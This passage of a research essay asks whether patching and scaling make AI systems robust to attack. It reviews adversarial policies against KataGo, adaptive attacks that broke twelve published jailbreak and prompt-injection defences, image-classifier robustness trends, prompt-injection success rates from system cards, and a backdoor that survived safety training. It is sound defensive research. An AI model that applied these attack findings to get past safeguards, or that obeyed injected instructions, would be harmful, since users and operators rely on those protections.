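These studies each tested a defence once, whereas real developers patch again after every failure. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a controlled test of that process. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The strongest freely available program, KataGo, plays far better than any person. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones and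 capturing the ring. This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Go should be an easy case for the defender. The attacker can make only legal moves, and in a game with one winner and one loser, a program doesn't have to become weaker to become robust. The ring attack is also simple enough to explain to a beginner in a few minutes.

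KataGo's developers had already begun to patch the program. From December 2022 they started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. The original attacker never beat the patched program. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the patched program, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and it won 92% of games with only a slight variation of the same trick. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. The developers added both tricks to the training games, but a new ring attack beat the next version too.

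Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until it stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved program. They also built a Go program on a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to test whether KataGo's older type of network was causing the weakness. The table shows how new attackers fared. Search is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64.

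| Defence | New attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, to December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
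| Transformer in place of the older network | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

Each repaired program usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, provided it searched a little, but its training did not protect it against the next variation. People find the variations similar and equally easy to defend against, so the program had evidently not learned the general idea of a ring. Because the developer had every advantage, this is strong evidence that patches do not generalise by themselves.

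The last rows of the table show a more mixed result. The separately trained attacker needed about 500 days of processor time to win over 60% of games at a search of 256, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to exploit the unpatched program. Nine rounds of patching had therefore not increased the processor time needed to beat the program when its search was shallow. Against a search of 4,096, however, the attacker was still winning only 4% of games when it stopped improving after 1,401 days, so patching had helped when the program could also search for longer.

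Tseng and colleagues suggest that patching against a large enough collection of attacks might protect against all attacks, since stopping any fixed attack took little computation. Their own collection was small, with nine attackers all produced by the same algorithm. They were limited to nine rounds by the search for attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the repairs.

### Twelve defences for language models

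*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2018 and 2020 tests to language models. It tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences used different methods, including special prompts, further training and filters, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of them. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

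The twelve included StruQ and Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Injections worked against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time in a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the time under adaptive attack. SecAlign's earlier success against a gradient search had seemed to show that training on simple injections generalises, but it now seems more likely that the success was specific to that search.

The figures measure whether a determined attacker can get through, not how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. Some attackers also received detailed feedback that a company would normally hide, such as a filter's confidence that each attempt was malicious. The researchers evaluated each defence using the tests from its original paper, with some additions, so an attack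 success rate of 95% against one defence and 71% against another doesn't show that the second is better.

A rate measured on a language model is also harder to interpret than one measured on a classifier. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an image attack has a limit on how much it may change the image and a clear test of success, while a jailbreak may be any text and its success depends on whether the answer is judged harmful. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

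### What survived

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was among the nine defences from 2018, and it withstood the attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, close to the original figure for the same perturbation budget, and concluded that their attacks did not contradict the original claims.

Another of the nine is a useful comparison because it is much closer to a patch. Its designers generated attacks on one model, added them to the training data of a second, and otherwise trained the second only on quick single-step attacks. It kept 15% accuracy at about half the budget. The two defenses used networks that differed in other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits the view of Nasr and colleagues that training on a fixed set of attacks fails, and that only searching for new ones during training has given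 meaningful robustness.

The nine rounds in Go also searched for new attacks during training, but very slowly. Finding an attack on an image takes only a few gradient steps, whereas each new attacker in Go had to be trained for a long time, and a good search for attacks on language models also takes a lot of compute. Training against attacks thus seems to generalise when the search takes little compute and the attacker is tightly constrained, but even then the classifier misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

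A defence that experts can break may still be worth having. If breaking a filter costs $500 in computing and a scam earns $50, the filter stops that scammer. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters block some unsophisticated attacks, although they broke every filter they tried. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that fail against attackers with full knowledge still work against those who can only submit inputs, which is often the more realistic case. An expensive attack can still become profitable if the attacker sells the method or uses it a thousand times before anyone notices, so a broken defence protects best when the developer also reacts quickly.

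Real attackers may also try less hard than researchers. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that, as of September 2022, only one of the cases it considered, the poisoning of a chatbot called Tay, resembled a real attack of a type that researchers study. Lohn and Hoffman wrote that laboratory attacks tended to be unreliable in practice. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher has to hide it in every frame and from every angle. These observations date from before the wide use of chatbots, which anyone can attack by typing a jailbreak.

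### Are published defences a fair sample of patches?

More than thirty peer-reviewed image defences had failed under later analysis by 2025, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), but nobody knows whether most published defences work. Carlini and colleagues searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted over ten years to a large preprint server and found 1,652 that might describe defences against adversarial examples. Of these, 211 had public code and differed enough from one another to be worth including. After a few hours' work on each, the researchers could get only 46 to run.

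Critics might have picked weak defences to test. The 2018 study avoids this problem because it took every defence from one conference that met its conditions. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen before they knew the results and reported on all of them, but thirteen is a small sample. Breaking all thirteen defences in a random sample would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 21% of all such defences hold (since 0.79^13 is about 0.05).

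However, their selection favoured variety and wasn't random. Tramèr and colleagues took only one defence for each idea. Carlini and colleagues left out most of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. This is sensible for anyone who wants to learn about attacks, but a method that partly works counts once, however many researchers use it, while each new idea that fails counts separately. The share of ideas that fail is therefore higher than the share of defended models that fail.

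Company patches differ from academic defences in other ways. An academic has to propose something new to get a paper accepted, while a company can retrain the same filter every week on thousands of real attacks. *Rapid Response* tested a similar approach with good results, though against attackers who did not adapt. But academics publish their code and invite others to break it. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack stopped working because of a narrow patch or a general improvement. Published research is therefore good evidence about new ideas for defences but much weaker evidence about steady maintenance.

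### When software writes the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own analysis. Much of a weak defence's protection came from the shortage of people who could do that analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do it. An agent receives an image defence's paper and code, and must write a program that produces images the defence gets wrong.

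In an early version of the test, the best agent broke 21% of the defences taken from real research code. In the version published later in 2025, a combination of agents broke 37%, compared with 87% of simplified defences written as exercises for students. The exercises are cleaned-up versions of defences from the research literature, so a good part of the difference comes from untidy code, and the 63% of real-code defences that survived aren't necessarily robust. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating a successful attack as conclusive evidence against a defence, since they may not have set up every defence as its designers would.

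By 2026, agents could improve attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack algorithms that succeeded every time against a language model with adversarial training, while the best earlier automated methods succeeded 82% of the time. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack one another's agents in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first attempt, but between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time, depending on the defender, when the attacker could study each response and try again for up to 15 rounds. A company that tested only first attempts would have thought all of these agents almost completely secure. However, the defenders kept no memory between rounds, and a company that monitors its users might have noticed somebody trying 15 times.

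*AutoDojo* (2026) adapts injections to each defence using a small number of queries. It reports that some defences still give protection, especially those that apply system-level principles, as structural defences do. We'd expect this if patches, unlike structural defences, depend on the attacker running out of ideas or money.

Defenders can use the same tools, and whether they gain more than attackers depends on how many flaws there are. Mozilla expects easier discovery to favour defenders because they can find every flaw first and fix it. The same would be true for a model whose weaknesses run out, and defenders would need less effort to find new attacks to train on, which was the main obstacle Tseng and colleagues met. But if the weaknesses never run out, automation only makes the next attack easier to find.

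### What would settle the question

Researchers could directly measure how much effort an attack takes after a patch. They would patch a model against a successful attack, then give the patched model to an attacker who had no part in making the patch and record how much computing, or how many attempts, the attacker needed to succeed half of the time. They would repeat this for many rounds. They would have to keep the model equally useful throughout, since a model can resist jailbreaks simply by refusing every request. They would also have to leave some kinds of attack out of every patch to test whether protection extends to them.

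If patches generalise, the price of an attack should rise. At 50% growth per round, a $100 attack would cost more than $330,000 after twenty rounds, and the price would have to rise for the omitted attacks too. If the price levels off at something an ordinary criminal can afford, patching is only maintenance, however fast the developer does it. The Go study has two points on such a curve, one before the first round and one after the ninth. They show no increase for a program that searches little and a large increase for a program that searches more, so an experiment with language models should also vary how long the model may reason before it answers.

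The companies that run the largest models are in the best position to test whether a patch stops more than the attack that prompted it. They have the old versions and the original attacks, and they can hire attackers who haven't seen either.

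## Does the weakness shrink as models improve?

Between versions, developers patch a model and train it on more data with more computing power. If the weakness is a defect of training, attacks should eventually almost never work, but if it is structural, their success rate should level off above zero.

### Image classifiers since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs against attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8/255, a common limit. Its maintainers test each entry with AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. The table shows an ordinary classifier and some of the best entries of their time.

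| Year | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs added | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images added | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images added | 93.7% | 73.7% |

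The error rate under attack more than halved, from 56% to 26%, and accuracy on unaltered images also rose. Much of the gain came from more training data, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues predicts. In 2020, one network design scored 57.1% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.9% when trained with extra photographs.

Progress has slowed, however. Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between 2018 and October 2020, but by only 8 more by 2024. The 2024 entry still ranked first in April 2026. The slowdown doesn't prove that researchers have hit a ceiling, because few still seem to be working on the problem. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024.

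In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly better result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.8% ordinary accuracy. They used adversarial training on a transformer, whereas the leaderboard's best entries use an older kind of network. The leaderboard doesn't list their model, and scores can fall when somebody designs a better attack. For example, one entry that added a processing step to the 2024 leader scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that step cut the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

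Bunzel measured how much accuracy on unaltered images models lose in exchange for this robustness. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models classify 93.7% of such images correctly on average, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% correctly. On ImageNet the difference is 13 percentage points, though that comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust models because some of the best ordinary ones were trained on enormous outside image collections. Both gaps have narrowed over time, as the training view predicts, but neither has closed. The transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues brings the CIFAR-10 gap below four points.

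### How far scaling could go

The 2024 leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, so E is the loss that would remain if both were infinitely large. If insufficient scale were the only cause of the weakness, E would correspond to almost perfect accuracy under attack.

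The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The network that scored 73.7% needed a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as much. A curve extended by a factor of a billion deserves little trust, especially when it was fitted to a single family of networks. But it does suggest that this kind of network, trained this way, won't become robust at any practical size.

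Scale has helped on larger photographs too. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network with about a billion parameters that reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at half the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. This was more than ten points above earlier work, and the network still classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. However, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks became easier as image resolution increased, which works against such gains.

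*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 comparison of image models, found a more encouraging trend. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 points, largely regardless of the training method. But that average covers random perturbations, masks and corrupted or unusual images. Random changes rarely line up with a network's weak directions, so a model can get much better at handling them and still be easy to fool with a gradient search.

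### People and the same altered images

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could do better than the predicted 90%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers labelled the altered versions of those images, and later the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

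People failed because some of the images no longer matched their labels. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. A robust network mostly ignores such patterns, so the attacker has to add something that looks like part of another animal or object. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and many of the objects are already hard to make out. Changing every colour value by 8 steps is sometimes enough to make a blurred horse look like a dog.

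Bartoldson and colleagues used the team's answers and GPT-4's to judge 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, and in the rest nobody could clearly see the labelled object. A classifier that still answers "horse" when the picture now shows a dog is making a mistake, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target for this test.

Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%, so bad test images can't explain the remaining 17-point gap. The correction favours the network, because the team looked for invalid images only among those the network got wrong. But the comparison favours people, because the attack targeted only the network.

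Small changes to an image can also mislead people. Bartoldson and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and collaborators, in which images made to fool ordinary networks also misled people who had limited time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and collaborators made small changes to detailed photographs by attacking robustly trained networks. These changes misled people more easily than changes made with ordinary networks, and more time to look didn't always help. As networks become more robust, attackers have to use changes that affect people too.

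Robust networks still differ from people in another way. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) took images of random noise and altered each one until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. Photographs of a CIFAR-10 class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions. The images that an ordinary network assigned to a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, so the network confidently classified a vast number of images that look like static to a person.

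Among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images, but even the most robust accepted far more than people would. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't become robust until this range is about as narrow as the human one. Their evidence is a correlation and a simplified geometric model. A network might judge static very badly and still be reliable on images close to real photographs, which are all the leaderboard tests. An attacker who isn't limited to small changes could use the static directly.

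### Larger language models

Size alone is an unreliable defence for language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. The attacker used the model's gradients to choose a short string to add to each text. When the task was to judge film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and one with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But in spam detection, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size, and in a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

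Adversarial training worked on models of every size, and on several tasks it cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation overall, because each example took more to process. During training, the attack string always came at the end of the text. When the attacker moved it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones lost much of theirs. When the attacker put it at the very beginning, no model was reliably protected.

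Howe and colleagues then compared the computing power each side needs. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to restore a 2% success rate. Attackers therefore gain more from extra computing power if the model stays the same size. For example, if each doubling by the defender forced the attacker to use 50% more, ten doublings would multiply the defender's computation by 1,024 and the attacker's by only about 58.

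However, a larger model starts from a better position. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data for one family of models and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times as large needs about four times as much computation for defensive training, but about ten times as much for its original training, since every model in the family learned from the same amount of text. Defence therefore takes a smaller share of the total computation as models grow. This supports the training view, although an attack that works nearly 10% of the time is still a serious problem.

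Other weaknesses follow different trends. In earlier studies collected by Canale, chatbots trained on human feedback became harder for human testers to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. But larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt to imitate it, and they were more susceptible to poisoning. Canale also planted a backdoor in models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. When it was unknown, a larger model didn't help much, and the backdoor survived general safety training at four of the five sizes.

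### Reasoning time as a defence

Many recent models write out private reasoning before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether letting o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer makes them harder to attack. They did no adversarial training for these tests. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a web page where an attacker had inserted instructions to write "COMPROMISED" instead. In others, it had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section that the attacker controlled. Most attacks worked less often when the model reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero.

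Adversarial training usually reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, while longer reasoning tends to improve it. This is probably the best evidence that greater general ability can make models more robust. The robustness benefit was much less reliable for requests for harmful information, because attackers found wordings that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Some attacks also tried to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues state that a safe model must be able to separate instructions from data, which their work does not address. Longer reasoning may help a model apply the boundary it has learned, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that, according to the inseparability argument, is missing.

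*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in 12 open models. The model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. The prompts told the models not to follow other instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply that rule. Extra reasoning made little difference against harmful requests.

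The effect reverses if attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured how often the reasoning contained something it shouldn't, such as a secret key. For one model facing prompt injection, the share of reasoning without such content fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to under 20% at 16,000. If every token had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, 100 tokens would reveal it about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80%. A secret in hidden reasoning usually does no harm, so this mainly matters for models that show their reasoning or use tools while reasoning.

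### Prompt-injection rates in 2026

AI companies publish the results of their own attack tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below are Anthropic's. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later the browser results, from a system card published in May.

| Model | Task | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
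|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | No | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | No | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | Yes | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | No | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Browsing | No | 1 | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | No | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | Yes | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browsing | No | 1 | 5.9% |

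In the browser test, the attack success rate against the models themselves fell from 50.7% to 5.9%. The extra safeguards made an even larger difference for Opus 4.8, so a low rate for a finished product may be weak evidence that the model inside it resists attacks. With the safeguards on and reasoning turned off, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded in any of the 129 test environments, so reasoning evidently didn't help there.

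Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 coding attacks. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 reported attack success rates of 0.41% for that model and 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Opus 4.8 may have been worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks, but Anthropic may also have used stronger attacks. Only results from the same test can show whether models are improving, and even those may mislead if developers trained the newer model on similar attacks.

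OpenAI's figures also depend on the kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. It failed against 3.77% of attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other outside content. OpenAI ran both tests itself. For GPT-5.5 in April, it published results only for attacks it already knew. Outside tests are rarer, but Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

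### One attempt and three hundred

A low success rate may still be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. If developers cut the success rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the attacker would need about 690 attempts for the same chance, which a program can send in minutes.

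Defenders can reply that real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one wording of an order will probably resist a similar one. The results for Opus 4.6 support this. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 79% of the time, but attackers needed 200 attempts to reach that rate. Attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and never succeeded in about a fifth.

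This correlation doesn't always favour the defender. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that attacks on every target succeed once in 100 attempts, or that attacks on one target in 100 succeed every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the weak target needs only one attempt. Jain and colleagues found uneven weaknesses of this kind. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of cases overall and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4.

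Attackers can also learn from failure. The highest first-attempt success rate in that study was 1%. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one success about 14% of the time, but attackers who studied each response reached 19% against one defender. Three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model, so a company that tests with only one will miss many of them.

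Repeated attempts are also easier to notice. A company that keeps getting suspicious emails from one sender can block the sender long before the 300th arrives. Each attempt also costs money and may reveal the method. These arguments are convincing when the attacker has to practise on the real target, but weaker when the attacker can first practise through an account with the same provider or on a downloaded copy of the model. An attack success rate of 0.5% may then be low enough for an assistant that can only draft replies, but not for one that can send payments.

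### Which trend would decide the matter

People who blame the weakness on training can cite rising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the fall in browser attacks and the benefits of longer reasoning. The 90% plateau also fits their view, since people do about as well on those images. Those who think the weakness is structural can cite the 17-point gap that remains on valid images, the accuracy robust classifiers still lose, and the enormous computing power needed for further progress. They can also accept the improvements in language models, because a structural weakness can become rarer without disappearing.

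For images, the most informative test would use only pictures that people can still recognise after the attack. If larger networks and better data brought robust accuracy close to human accuracy, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, the training view would be right for attacks of that size. If the loss stopped shrinking over several further increases in scale, despite serious continued research, that would favour the structural view.

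For language models, testers could track how much effort an attack takes across generations of models, as they would across rounds of patching. They should include targets the attacker has practised on, and give each new model's attackers the best tools available at the time. If the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success rose from 70 to 700 and then to 7,000 over three generations, training would be reducing the weakness faster than attackers improve, even without proof that it will reach zero. If the number rises against old attacks but drops back whenever a better attacking model appears, developers are only keeping pace with attackers.
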